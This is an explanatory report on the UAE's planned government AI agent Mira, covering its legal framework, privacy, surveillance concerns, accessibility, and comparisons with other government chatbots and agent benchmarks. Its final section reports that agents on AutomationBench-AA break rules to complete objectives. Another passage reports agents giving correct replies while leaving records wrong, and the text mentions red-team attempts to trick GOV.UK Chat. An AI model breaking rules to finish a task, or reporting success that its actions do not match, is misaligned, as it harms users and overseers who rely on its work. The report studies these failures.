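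A log of Mira's actions would need to include the user's original words and the details he saw before confirming. If he spoke, it would need the recording as well as the transcript, since the mistake may have happened in transcription. An AI summary would not be enough, because it might leave out his remark about the new passport.

Mira could also ask him to sign the application with UAE Pass instead of tapping "confirm". The highest grade of electronic signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one, and the signing device must not change the data or hide it from him before he signs. This would give him a fair chance to spot the old number but make it harder to disown the application later. Few people check a passport number digit by digit, so it would help if Mira pointed out that the number matched the one on his last application.

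### The decree-law of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 news organisations reported a third law, which covers the use of AI in federal entities. According to Al Bayan, it lets the entities use AI in their work and decisions without each existing law having to be amended. Using AI does not transfer an entity's powers to the software, so ICP remains responsible for decisions about permits even when it uses Mira.

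The decree-law does not let AI take over an entity's discretion, meaning the choices that a law leaves to the entity's judgement, but AI may still analyse a case and recommend an outcome. Checking whether a passport number matches takes no discretion, so software could probably return the husband's application on its own. Deciding whether to excuse his fine may well require an official.

Human oversight must suit the use, its risks and how independently the system works. One service might need an official to approve every refusal, while another might need an official to check a sample each month. Entities can apparently automate a decision under some form of oversight unless another law expressly forbids it.

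Al Amir (2026) reported in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that people also gain a right to know when AI played a substantive role in preparing a decision that affects them legally. Al Bayan adds that secrecy and security can limit this disclosure. Neither account mentions a duty to explain how the AI reached its result. The husband might learn that ICP used an agent to check his application, but not why the agent rejected it.

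The law does not cover AI that only writes, analyses or suggests and cannot choose a course of action or carry one out with other tools. It should cover Mira when Mira submits an application, but it probably does not cover U-Ask's answers. It also seems not to cover a tool that advises an official to refuse a permit, even if the official always follows the advice.

The law applies to outside companies when they carry out government tasks, so the government can't avoid it by hiring a contractor to run Mira. It's less clear whether the law covers GDRFA, since GDRFA is a Dubai body.

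Much of users' protection depends on general rules that the Cabinet still has to issue, covering how entities assess AI systems and who supervises their use. The Cabinet has about three months to put them in place before Mira opens. The reports don't mention compensation, penalties for entities that break the law or a deadline for correcting mistakes.

### Getting the fine cancelled

The decree-law preserves people's existing rights to file a grievance, object, appeal or ask for a review, and the deadlines for each, but it does not appear to create new rights. The husband would normally start with a grievance to ICP. If that failed, he could ask a federal court to annul the decision. Federal procedure generally allows 60 days from when a person learns of a decision, and a grievance interrupts that period. If ICP's notice went only to Mira, he and ICP might disagree about when the 60 days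 began.

He may also have trouble finding a decision to challenge. If ICP returned the form and waited for a correction, it never refused the renewal, so the fine might be the only thing he could contest.

To get compensation, he would have to rely on the Civil Transactions Law, the general law on contracts and harm to others. A thoroughly revised version took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), so courts have had little time to interpret it. He would have to show that the government's mistake caused his loss, and ICP could answer that he had confirmed the data. Mira's supplier might have to repay the government under a contract, but that wouldn't necessarily get him compensation.

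Hardly anyone will go to court over 2,000 dirhams. It would help more if ICP cancelled the fine whenever the log showed that a person had asked in time and given the right information. If the husband had typed the wrong number himself, ICP could fairly expect him to pay. The government has not announced a rule for either case.

### What happens when one assistant can reach every record?

At the launch, Sheikh Mohammed gave examples involving schools, hospitals, pensions, investments and passports. A school might know that a child has moved to another class, and a clinic might know that the mother has missed two appointments, but neither sees the other's file. Someone who could see both files, along with the family's address and income, might work out that the parents were separating.

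Sharing records between ministries can also improve privacy, because a ministry can ask people for less information, and people can stop sending passport scans to offices that may keep them for years.

The decree-law limits AI systems to data for an authorised purpose. The protection this gives depends on how broadly the entities define that purpose. If the purpose is "renew this permit", Mira has no reason to open the wife's medical file, except perhaps to check whether she passed a required health test, but "provide government services" could cover almost any record.

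Proactive services create pressure for the broader definition. The National's editorial described the government's aim of predicting people's needs, and the government can't tell who might need an allowance without looking through the records of people who haven't asked for one. The data law calls this kind of prediction profiling when it concerns things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. Companies that do it on a large scale have to assess the risks first. Government entities are exempt from that duty, though the decree-law now requires a separate risk assessment for the AI they use.

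Conversations with Mira would create a new and revealing record. A resident who has just lost his job might ask how long he can stay in the country, then whether his children can finish the school year. No ministry would have known about those worries before. He could read the answers on a web page without giving his name. Mira could also answer general questions without a login, but officials have not said whether it will.

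Relatives may be a more common threat to privacy than officials. A husband who sponsors his wife can renew her permit, but that shouldn't let him see her medical appointments. A teenager might want to ask about counselling without a parent reading the chat. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could find more in one assistant than in any single ministry's app, unless Mira requires a face scan before showing sensitive records.

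Asking users for permission each time would help a little. The data law requires consent to be specific and easy to withdraw, but that law doesn't bind the government. Consent would also mean less if Mira were the only way to renew a permit, since a family that refused could lose its right to stay.

### Assurances and the record on surveillance

The government has mostly offered assurances about accountability and security. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, said that AI may inform decisions but that responsibility and authority must stay with people (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The Cabinet has also adopted a policy on the security, ethics and governance of data in health AI and approved the drafting of a federal law on it (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). These measures, the December decree-law and the plan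 to host most systems on the government's own infrastructure are real commitments, but the evidence for them is still limited to what officials have promised and enacted. No independent audit of Mira appears to be public, and none of the assurances covers when the security services may read what people tell it.

Human rights and privacy researchers worry about that because of the UAE's past. In 2016 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that text messages sent to Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, contained a link that would have installed spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on his phone. It concluded that the UAE government was probably behind the attempt. A court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018, and Human Rights Watch and the Gulf Centre for Human Rights reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used his emails and WhatsApp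 messages with rights groups against him.

Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the devices of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Three of the former staff later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges in the United States. In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry said separate reports that the country had targeted journalists with NSO's spyware were "categorically false".

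The closest comparison to Mira is ToTok, a free messaging and calling app that was popular in the UAE. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the UAE government used it to track people's conversations and movements. The app's makers denied this. The security researcher Patrick Wardle analyzed the app and found no hidden malware. Like many apps, ToTok requested access to data such as contacts and location, and users agreed. The Associated Press later linked ToTok to G42, which is now one of FedAI's partners.

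None of this shows that the government plans to use Mira for surveillance. Most of the cases involve secret operations against particular people, and the state already holds the records that Mira will fetch. A security agency could presumably ask for someone's pension file today. Mira adds easier access to many records at once and a history of what people have asked. Concern about surveillance is reasonable because the data law exempts the security authorities, and outsiders would have no obvious way to find out if those authorities were using the conversations.

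The government could partly address this concern by letting people see who has opened their records. Estonia does this on its state portal, with exceptions for some investigations. A similar page for Mira would discourage ordinary officials from looking up their neighbours, though it would not reveal secret operations.

### Al Marri's four conditions

Ali Al Marri, of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, told Al Bayan on launch day that to succeed, Mira needed data privacy, accurately executed transactions, human oversight and a way to reach staff when necessary. Two weeks later, the decree-law partly covered three of these four requirements.

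| Condition | Published rule | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | AI systems may use data only for an authorised purpose | A general right to see and correct records, and a regulator that clearly hears complaints about ministries |
| Accurate execution | Entities must assess risks and check that a system suits the service | A limit on errors and a deadline for correcting them |
| Human oversight | Review must match the risk and the system's independence | Details of which decisions a person must take |
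| Reaching staff | None announced | A right to speak to a person, and a maximum wait |

Every service makes some mistakes, so an accuracy standard needs a numerical limit on errors, and the right limit depends on the service. A 1% error rate would be annoying for appointment bookings, but for residence permits it could leave thousands of families with a problem like the couple's. The decree-law can't settle how often AI agents make such errors.

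Of these conditions, the option of reaching staff would have helped the husband most. Human handover, which passes a case from the assistant to a member of staff, can fail even when somebody answers. If the employee can't see the conversation, the husband has to explain everything again. An employee who works for Mira rather than ICP may be unable to change the application and can only send ICP a message, while the fine keeps growing.

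A good handover would give the case to someone at ICP who can correct it, and stop the fine from growing in the meantime. Mira should also hand over some cases before anyone asks, for example when ICP returns an application and the deadline is near.

### People who cannot use Mira

Smartphones are nearly universal in the UAE, so a phone-based service will reach most people. But a labourer may share a phone or run out of data, and an elderly person may use one only for calls. Others can send a message easily but wouldn't notice that an assistant had misunderstood a legal question.

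People who can't use Mira on their own phones can manage as long as the service centres stay open. If Mira became the only channel, they would depend on somebody else's phone. Many residents already pay typing centres, private offices that fill in government forms. If a clerk there needed a customer's UAE Pass to use Mira, the clerk might be able to see far more than the form requires. The government could prevent this by letting people authorise a relative or clerk for one task, as a bank customer can authorise someone to collect a card.

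Mira could make services easier or harder to use for people with disabilities. A blind person may find a conversation much easier than a form with 40 fields. But a speech-only service would shut out many deaf people, and software often misinterprets impaired speech. Someone with an intellectual disability may need a patient employee more than a faster app. The UAE has had a federal law on the rights of people with disabilities since 2006. The Ministry of Family's service at the Mira Lab was issuing disability cards, so some of the people who most need an alternative to Mira may be among its early users.

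Bin Taliah promised that people would be able to use their own languages, and many residents speak Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Bengali or Tagalog. But language models usually do worse in languages with little written text online, such as Balochi. Users may not notice when a fluent answer is slightly wrong, so they may not look for help. The government could publish which languages it has tested for each service and offer an interpreter for the rest.

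The electronic transactions law offers some protection against a single digital channel because it doesn't oblige anyone to deal electronically. But it lets authorities infer consent from conduct, so someone who has used Mira once might appear to have agreed. It also doesn't stop another law from making digital applications compulsory or require ministries to keep a service counter open.

Denmark made digital post from the government compulsory in 2014 but lets people who can't use it opt out and receive paper letters. A similar exemption would let the UAE close most of its counters without cutting anyone off from services. People would have to be able to apply for it in person or by phone, since those who can't use Mira couldn't apply through it.

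## How have similar government assistants performed?

Several other governments have opened AI assistants to the public, and their results are the closest thing to evidence about Mira. Outsiders know most about the assistants that only answer questions. Nearly every figure on assistants that carry out transactions comes from the governments that run them.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. It used Microsoft's AI and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. It could explain rules but could not file applications.

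In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked the chatbot about city rules and found that some of its answers would lead people to break them. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. Ten of The Markup's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. All ten got the answer no, but the correct answer is yes.

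The reporters chose their questions, so their test can't show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. But the ten matching answers are still worrying, because a landlord who doubted the first answer and asked again would probably have become more confident in it.

By then the chatbot had been available for about five months. Mistakes like these are hard to detect from usage figures, because the landlord has no reason to complain and the tenant he turns away never sees the chat.

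New York City kept the chatbot online and added stronger warnings. Then mayor Eric Adams admitted that it was wrong in some areas and said the city would fix it. In January 2026, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he would close it to save money, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. It went offline soon afterwards, nearly two years after The Markup's report.

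### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the national website GOV.UK, took much longer to release its assistant. GDS had a prototype in July 2023 but did not open GOV.UK Chat to everyone with the GOV.UK app until 26 March 2026. It then waited seven weeks before publicising the launch, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from published guidance and has no access to anyone's records. When a parent asks how to apply for free childcare, a filter first checks that the question is appropriate. A language model then classifies the request, since a greeting or a request for personal advice needs a different response. If the guidance answers the question, a search finds passages with a similar meaning, favouring current, authoritative pages. The model writes an answer from those passages, with links, and a second filter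 checks it before the parent sees it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the process.

MyCity also drew on official pages, so good sources alone don't make a chatbot reliable. GDS put far more work into checking the answers. In the first of its two public pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the second.

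*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest tests to 90 per cent. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. This test is stricter than checking only for false statements, and many of the answers that failed it covered only part of the question.

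Chat answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure refers only to the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 suitable questions got an accurate answer. GDS measured all of this itself. During the pilots, the safety filters blocked all 508 attempts to trick Chat into a harmful response. The AI Security Institute, another government body, helped to test the filters.

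The satisfaction figures are much less reliable. GDS reported that 73 per cent of app users found Chat useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. It analysed only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so these percentages appear to represent 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the real satisfaction rate could easily be 50 or 75 per cent.

In Chat's first seven weeks in the GOV.UK app, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, about two each. The app had 563,000 registered users by May, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so fewer than 2 per cent of them had tried Chat. GDS hadn't advertised Chat, so its early uptake is weak evidence of how popular it will become. But ministers hope it will relieve government call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day. Chat received about a seventh of that number of questions in seven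 weeks.

GOV.UK Chat was still officially experimental in August 2026, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The app itself was still a test version, according to GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025).

Many people want more help than Chat can give them. Some pilot users asked for an adviser who could see their personal information, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) is working on a way to pass users to a department's staff within the same chat. The comments under its blog post *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) give a rough idea of the demand. Readers asked GDS to cancel a visa application, change a phone number and help with a failed login, and staff had to remove personal details from several comments. Most of these requests needed somebody to look up or change a record, which Mira is supposed to do.

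### Britain's plan for an agent

In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models run GOV.UK Chat, to build and pilot an agent. It will first help job seekers find work, training and government support, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*.

Most of that is still guidance. The government's announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, gives a later example much closer to Mira. When someone moves house, an agent could update the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral register. A national rollout could begin in late 2027, around when the UAE wants every federal service to be on Mira.

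The British government does not appear to have published results from the pilot. According to DIGIT, it has said it will continue at each step only if the technology proves safe and reliable, so late 2027 is a possible date rather than a deadline. Nobody has promised to connect every government service by then.

### Estonia's Bürokratt

Estonia set out to connect many assistants instead of building a single one. Its government published the idea for Bürokratt in 2020, and the first agencies were using it by 2022.

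Each agency prepares its own chatbot for the questions it receives. If someone asks the police chatbot about a shop refund, the network is meant to pass the question to the consumer protection agency, so the user doesn't have to know which agency is responsible. When a chatbot has no suitable answer, a staff member can take over the conversation. The original plan went much further, letting people get services from across the state by speaking to one virtual assistant.

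Bürokratt began with older language software that matches a question to an answer staff have already approved. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* called such systems "boring but more accurate" than large language models. That is plausible for common questions, because the software can't invent a rule. But it can still choose the wrong answer, and staff have to write an answer for every topic.

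Estonia does not seem to have published an accuracy rate for the network, or any evidence that people routinely use it to complete transactions involving several agencies. That is disappointing, since Estonia already had a national digital identity and a system for exchanging data between agencies when the project began. The plan needed both, but they didn't ensure that every agency would join or prepare its services for use through conversation.

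### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukrainians use the Diia app and portal to carry identity documents and access government services. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation added an assistant, Diia.AI, to the portal. Users could ask it questions, as with GOV.UK Chat, and could also request an income certificate in the conversation and receive the finished document. Issuing that certificate was the only service Diia.AI could complete at launch.

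The ministry put a separate agent in the phone app on 14 May 2026. At first, it could issue residence records for adults and children and take payment for traffic fines. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*, the ministry counted 3 million users in the agent's first month.

Diia has about 24 million users, according to *Diia will start offering citizens the government services they need* (Internetua, 2026, in Ukrainian), so about one in eight tried the agent within a month. By comparison, the portal assistant attracted just over 350,000 people between autumn 2025 and June 2026, who sent 2 million messages, or about six each.

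The phone agent probably spread faster because people already had the app and needed those records. If Mira requires a new app, the government will need to persuade people to install it, whereas UAE Pass is already on millions of phones.

The 3 million figure counts users, and the ministry doesn't seem to have published how many of them got what they asked for. Some may have opened the agent, given up and used the app's ordinary menu. There is no public error rate either. Diia.AI is therefore strong evidence that a government can offer transactions through an AI agent on a large scale, but weak evidence about how well the agent works.

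Ukraine has added features gradually. In July 2026 the ministry introduced spoken conversation on the portal, partly for older people and those with poor eyesight. Once users turn it on in their profile settings, the assistant reads its answers aloud and shows the text on screen, according to *Voice assistant in Diia.AI* (2026, in Russian). In October the phone app still lacked the feature, but the ministry hoped to add it by the end of the year.

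The ministry also planned to launch its first proactive service by the end of 2026. The app would use basic facts in government records, such as whether someone is a student, to suggest payments and programmes they could claim. Internetua reported that the team was still deciding how to present the suggestions without annoying people.

### Abu Dhabi's TAMM

TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services app, is the closest precedent for Mira because it serves part of the same population and already combines the services of many government bodies. The app offered hundreds of services before Abu Dhabi added an AI assistant, which was available by 2024. People can ask the assistant about a service and continue to the transaction without leaving the app. They can also photograph a problem in the street, such as a pothole, and the app will report it to the right authority.

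In October 2025 Abu Dhabi announced TAMM AutoGov, a feature for recurring tasks. A resident who turns it on can let the app renew a licence, pay a bill or arrange a medical appointment when it is due, without being asked each time.

TAMM now offers more than 1,200 services, according to Bin Bishr. That figure covers the whole app, and most of those services were first available through ordinary forms and menus. Abu Dhabi doesn't appear to have said how many of them a person can complete by conversation alone, how many people use the assistant or how often it makes mistakes. No independent evaluation of the assistant seems to be public.

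Abu Dhabi spent years getting services into one app, with one login and one payment system, before it added an assistant. If the assistant misunderstands a request, the user can still find the service in the menu. The federal government never finished bringing its services together on u.ae, so it now has to connect them while it introduces the assistant.

TAMM also covers fewer of the difficult cases. Abu Dhabi's own agencies run most of its services, but foreign residents still depend on ICP for residence visas.

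### Is Mira the first of its kind?

MyCity, Bürokratt and the UAE's own U-Ask all came before Mira. Headlines that call Mira the first, such as TAG 91.1's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services*, are therefore wrong if taken literally.

Mira also isn't the first government assistant to carry out transactions as well as answer questions. Diia.AI was issuing income certificates more than a year before the UAE presented Mira, and by May 2026 Ukrainians could pay fines through the phone agent. GDS said Ukraine's "pioneering work" inspired its own plans for transactions in GOV.UK Chat.

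The UAE already has an AI assistant, TAMM, that covers many public bodies and acts before a user asks, as Mira would. But TAMM belongs to one emirate, and Ukraine's agents complete only a short list of tasks.

Mira could become the first assistant through which people can complete every service of a national government, but so far this is only a plan. The United States similarly wants to make America.gov, a chatbot it opened in September 2026, the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

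Several governments have claimed or hoped to be first in using AI agents for public services. Ukraine called Diia.AI the first national AI agent to provide public services, and Abu Dhabi called AutoGov the world's first AI public servant. A British minister hoped that Britain could be the first country to use AI agents "at scale". Each description may be defensible, depending on how the government defines the category.

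### What the cases have in common

| Assistant | Opened | Tasks | Reported use | Accuracy or completion | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | October 2023 | Answered business questions | Unknown | Unlawful advice found by The Markup; no overall error rate | Closed |
| GOV.UK Chat | March 2026, after pilots | Answers questions from guidance | 7,800 people in seven weeks | 90% of answers accurate in GDS's own tests | Open in the app, still experimental |
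| British agent | No national launch yet | Job guidance first, possibly transactions later | No figures published | No results published | Rollout possible from late 2027 |
| Bürokratt | 2022 | Answers questions and connects people to staff | No overall figure | No overall figure | No sign yet of one assistant for all services |
| Diia.AI, portal | September 2025 | Answers questions and issues documents | 350,000 people by June 2026 | No figures published | Open, with speech |
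| Diia.AI, phone agent | May 2026 | Issues residence records and takes fine payments | 3 million people in a month | No figures published | Open |
| TAMM | Assistant by 2024, AutoGov in 2025 | Answers questions and helps complete services | No separate figure for the assistant | No figures published | Open |

Diia.AI started with one document, and its phone agent started with three tasks. GOV.UK Chat started with no transactions. Only TAMM had many services from the start, because its assistant was added to an app that already worked.

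Ukraine also chose easy tasks. Officials don't normally have to make a judgement about a residence record or a traffic fine. Mira's first group of services is due to include residency and passport renewals, which ICP has to decide whether to approve. So the UAE plans to give Mira harder tasks on its first day than Ukraine gave its phone agent eight months after Diia.AI opened.

Expanding from a few services to many has been slow elsewhere. Britain ran AI projects across government in 2025 and 2026, including GOV.UK Chat. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that teams had little trouble finding and testing uses for AI but struggled with purchasing rules, poor data and proving the benefits early on. Departments also kept repeating one another's work. GDS concluded that a central team should solve shared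 problems once and concentrate on fewer, larger projects. These findings support the UAE's decision to build a common platform, but not its timetable.

How quickly a government finds an assistant's mistakes depends on who is checking. Journalists found them in New York, while GDS found many of Chat's mistakes by reading its conversations. Chat sometimes failed because people had asked ambiguous questions, so GDS let it ask them what they meant. The UAE could also read Mira's conversations and check which applications ICP rejected or sent back. If people who applied through Mira were rejected more often than similar people who used ICP's own form, that would indicate a problem.

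In every case people could still get help in other ways. GOV.UK Chat users can open the guidance on the website, which GDS encourages them to check. Ukrainians can use Diia's menus, and New Yorkers could call the city. These governments haven't published figures showing that people stopped using the older channels after an assistant was introduced. If the UAE made Mira the only way to get federal services, it would be doing something none of these governments has tried.

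### How far does the comparison hold?

The UAE has about 11 million people, far more than Estonia but far fewer than Ukraine or Britain. If Diia can serve 3 million people in a month, the number of users alone is unlikely to overwhelm Mira.

The Cabinet's authority is a bigger difference. It ordered every federal entity to connect, whereas GDS asked interested departments to send an email when it wanted to try transactions in GOV.UK Chat. Mira may therefore avoid the problem that seems to have held back Bürokratt, which was a good plan but let agencies join at their own pace. Ukraine is somewhere in between, with a powerful digital ministry and a war that has made online services more urgent. Its chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, told Euronews that this pressure was speeding up the use of AI, EconoTimes reported.

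But the freedom to wait helped GDS. It took two years and eight months to get from a prototype to a public assistant that only answers questions, and it raised the assistant's accuracy considerably in that time. Models are much better now than in 2023, so the UAE shouldn't need as long. However, the UAE has announced a launch month but hasn't announced a standard that Mira must reach first.

The examples from other countries fit the UAE worst in the populations they serve. Nearly nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners. Diia mostly deals with citizens whose records are in Ukrainian registers, while many people in the UAE rely on documents issued abroad, such as a birth certificate from Kerala or a degree from Manila. This difference matters much more for a first application than for a renewal, which starts from an existing record.

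Each added language requires more testing. Ukraine can test its agents mainly in Ukrainian. If the UAE offered all 1,633 digital services in ten languages, it would have more than 16,000 combinations of service and language to check. TAMM's experience would be the most useful here because Abu Dhabi's mix of residents is similar to that of the country as a whole. The federal government could presumably ask Abu Dhabi how often the assistant fails and in which languages, even if the emirate never publishes that data.

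Finally, outsiders may find it harder to discover Mira's mistakes than MyCity's. Anyone could type a question into MyCity, so several reporters could check the same answer. To test a passport renewal on Mira, a reporter would need a UAE Pass account and a real passport, and would have difficulty repeating the test. UAE law also makes it a crime to spread false news online, which might discourage people from reporting an error unless they were certain of it.

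## How reliably can AI agents carry out such transactions?

Governments have published hardly any completion rates for their assistants, so the best evidence comes from tests in which AI agents serve simulated customers and change simulated records. In the newest tests, the best agents complete between half and nearly all of the tasks. The UAE government does not appear to have published results for Mira on any such test.

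### A customer with two requests

The best-known tests belong to the τ-bench (tau-bench) family from Sierra, an American company that makes AI customer service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent must work out what the customer wants, follow a company's written rules, and use software tools to look up and change records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a program then compares the company's database with what it should contain. For example, an agent fails if it promises a refund but never issues it.

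In a banking version from March 2026, the rules are spread over 698 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes one task in which a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find the policy for each request, notice that the two requests interact, and handle them in the right order. It then has to carry out several procedures that only the documents describe. Later the customer makes a claim that contradicts the bank's policy, and the agent has to refuse it. If the agent skips a step or does one out of order, the records end up wrong and it fails the whole task.

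Government requests can be just as complicated. A man might ask Mira to renew his wife's residence permit and pay an old fine, without knowing that the fine blocks the renewal. If Mira submitted the renewal first, ICP might reject it.

### The best scores in late 2026

The top score on the banking test has doubled in nine months. In March OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 per cent, Sierra reported. The best score is now 51.3 per cent, from the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not list the banking test among the nine in the company's main index, so the company may not have run the newest models on it, and they could score higher.

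Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave agents the relevant documents, the best agent completed only about 40 per cent of the tasks. A well-organised catalogue of services would help Mira but would not be enough for requests this complicated.

Agents do far better when the procedure is clear. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, where they guide customers through fixing phone problems, the top score is 99.1 per cent. When the first τ-bench appeared in 2024, the best agents failed more than half its tasks.

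Three other tests from 2026 fall in between. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen agents on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and payments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* covers office work across several business apps.

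| Test | Simulated work | Best score | Top model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Fixing phone problems with a customer | 99.1% of tasks | JT-35B-Flash, level with GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Sales, travel, payments and support | 83.6% of tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Banerjee and colleagues |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across business apps | 79.3% of objectives, with no credit if the agent breaks a rule | Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis |
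| Thinkingbox | Retail, travel, insurance and staff support | 66.5% of tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues |
| τ³-Banking | Bank support with 698 documents | 51.3% of tasks | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |

The tests in the table differ too much to be used to rank the models, but the results suggest how much the kind of task matters. Paying a traffic fine through Mira is probably more like the telecom test, while getting a newborn's first residence permit, which requires documents from several authorities and a foreign consulate, is more like the banking test.

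Real results could be better or worse than these. *J-tau* (2026) points out that some τ-bench tasks are impossible to solve or have no single right answer, so some failures come from flaws in the test. A ministry can also tune an agent to one service for months, which the testers did not do. But the simulated customers in Thinkingbox cooperate and never change their goal, whereas a real applicant may get annoyed, forget a detail or ask for something else halfway through.

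### When the reply is right and the record is wrong

In one trial by Banerjee and colleagues, an agent gave the customer a correct reply and took the right actions in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The mistake showed up only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

Across the sixteen agents, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed another check, about one in ten of the runs in which the researchers checked the reply. A person using Mira would normally see only the reply, so mistakes like this would not show up in satisfaction surveys until someone noticed a double payment or an expired permit.

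Technical monitoring could also miss these failures. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally, without a crash or error message, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. To catch them, ICP would have to compare people's requests with its records afterwards.

### Why repeated success matters

Language models vary in how they respond, so an agent can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Li and colleagues therefore ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single attempts but completed only 47.5 per cent of the tasks all 20 times. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 11 per cent every time. Visitors watching a demonstration at a technology fair could easily have seen this model succeed at nearly every task.

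The result for Claude is more encouraging than it looks, because it was dependable on nearly half of the tasks and its failures were concentrated in the others. If the failures had been spread evenly, it would have completed almost none of the tasks 20 times in a row, since 0.665 to the power of 20 is about 0.0003. If Mira's failures cluster in the same way, the government could test each service repeatedly and open the dependable ones first.

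Small error rates matter more in long procedures. Suppose a renewal takes 12 steps, and Mira gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 98.8 per cent. For 99 per cent of renewals to go through correctly, each step would have to succeed about 99.92 per cent of the time.

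At the 2025 volume of 308 million federal transactions, a 1% error rate would mean about 3 million errors a year.

These calculations are only illustrative. Nobody outside the government knows Mira's error rate, and many of the 308 million transactions would never pass through it. Steps also don't fail independently, since one misunderstanding at the start can make every later step wrong. Checks and corrections reduce the harm too. If they caught nine errors in ten before anyone lost money or a permit, about 300,000 of the 3 million would remain.

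### Arabic dialects, Malayalam and other languages

Mira is meant to take requests in people's own languages, but τ-bench is mainly in English. Other researchers have extended it to five more languages, mostly by machine translation. *J-tau* says this makes the conversations unnatural, and presents a Japanese version built to avoid the problem. High scores on the English tests are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would serve a Malayalam speaker.

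Leading models read several of the UAE's main languages well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported scores of about 90 per cent in Arabic and Hindi and 89 per cent in Bengali on a professionally translated exam. But the exam uses multiple-choice questions in formal language, whereas a resident might write to Mira in Urdu with Latin letters and mix in English words such as "visa" and "sponsor".

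Speech is harder, especially in dialect. Talafha and colleagues (2024), in *Casablanca*, collected 48 hours of speech in eight Arabic dialects, including Emirati, and found that the speech recognisers of the time made frequent mistakes. Accuracy also varied widely among the languages of foreign residents. In Radford and colleagues' *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's Whisper made far more errors in Malayalam and Bengali than in Hindi, Urdu or Tagalog. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since, so these results are out of date. The gaps between languages may have lasted longer, because they depend partly on how much recorded speech developers can find.

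Voice agents are also catching up with text agents. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent completed 30 per cent of τ-bench's tasks in August 2025 and 67 per cent in April 2026, compared with about 85 per cent for the best text agents. If the gap persists, people who speak to Mira because they find reading difficult would get less reliable service.

The industry ministry's guide to Emirati dialect suggests that some developers in the UAE take the problem seriously. The government could also test speech recognition on recordings of real calls. Barres, a co-author of the τ-knowledge research, announced a public test of this kind in April 2026, with 4,270 utterances from customer calls in five locales. A UAE version would need a separate score for each language, since a good average could hide poor results in Malayalam.

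### Breaking a rule to finish the job

Agents sometimes break a rule to complete a task. On AutomationBench-AA, Gemini 4 Neon completes 94 per cent of the objectives if rule violations don't count and 79.3 per cent if they do. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the test in July, every model it tested broke some rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the most careful of the leading models, completed 15 objectives for each violation.

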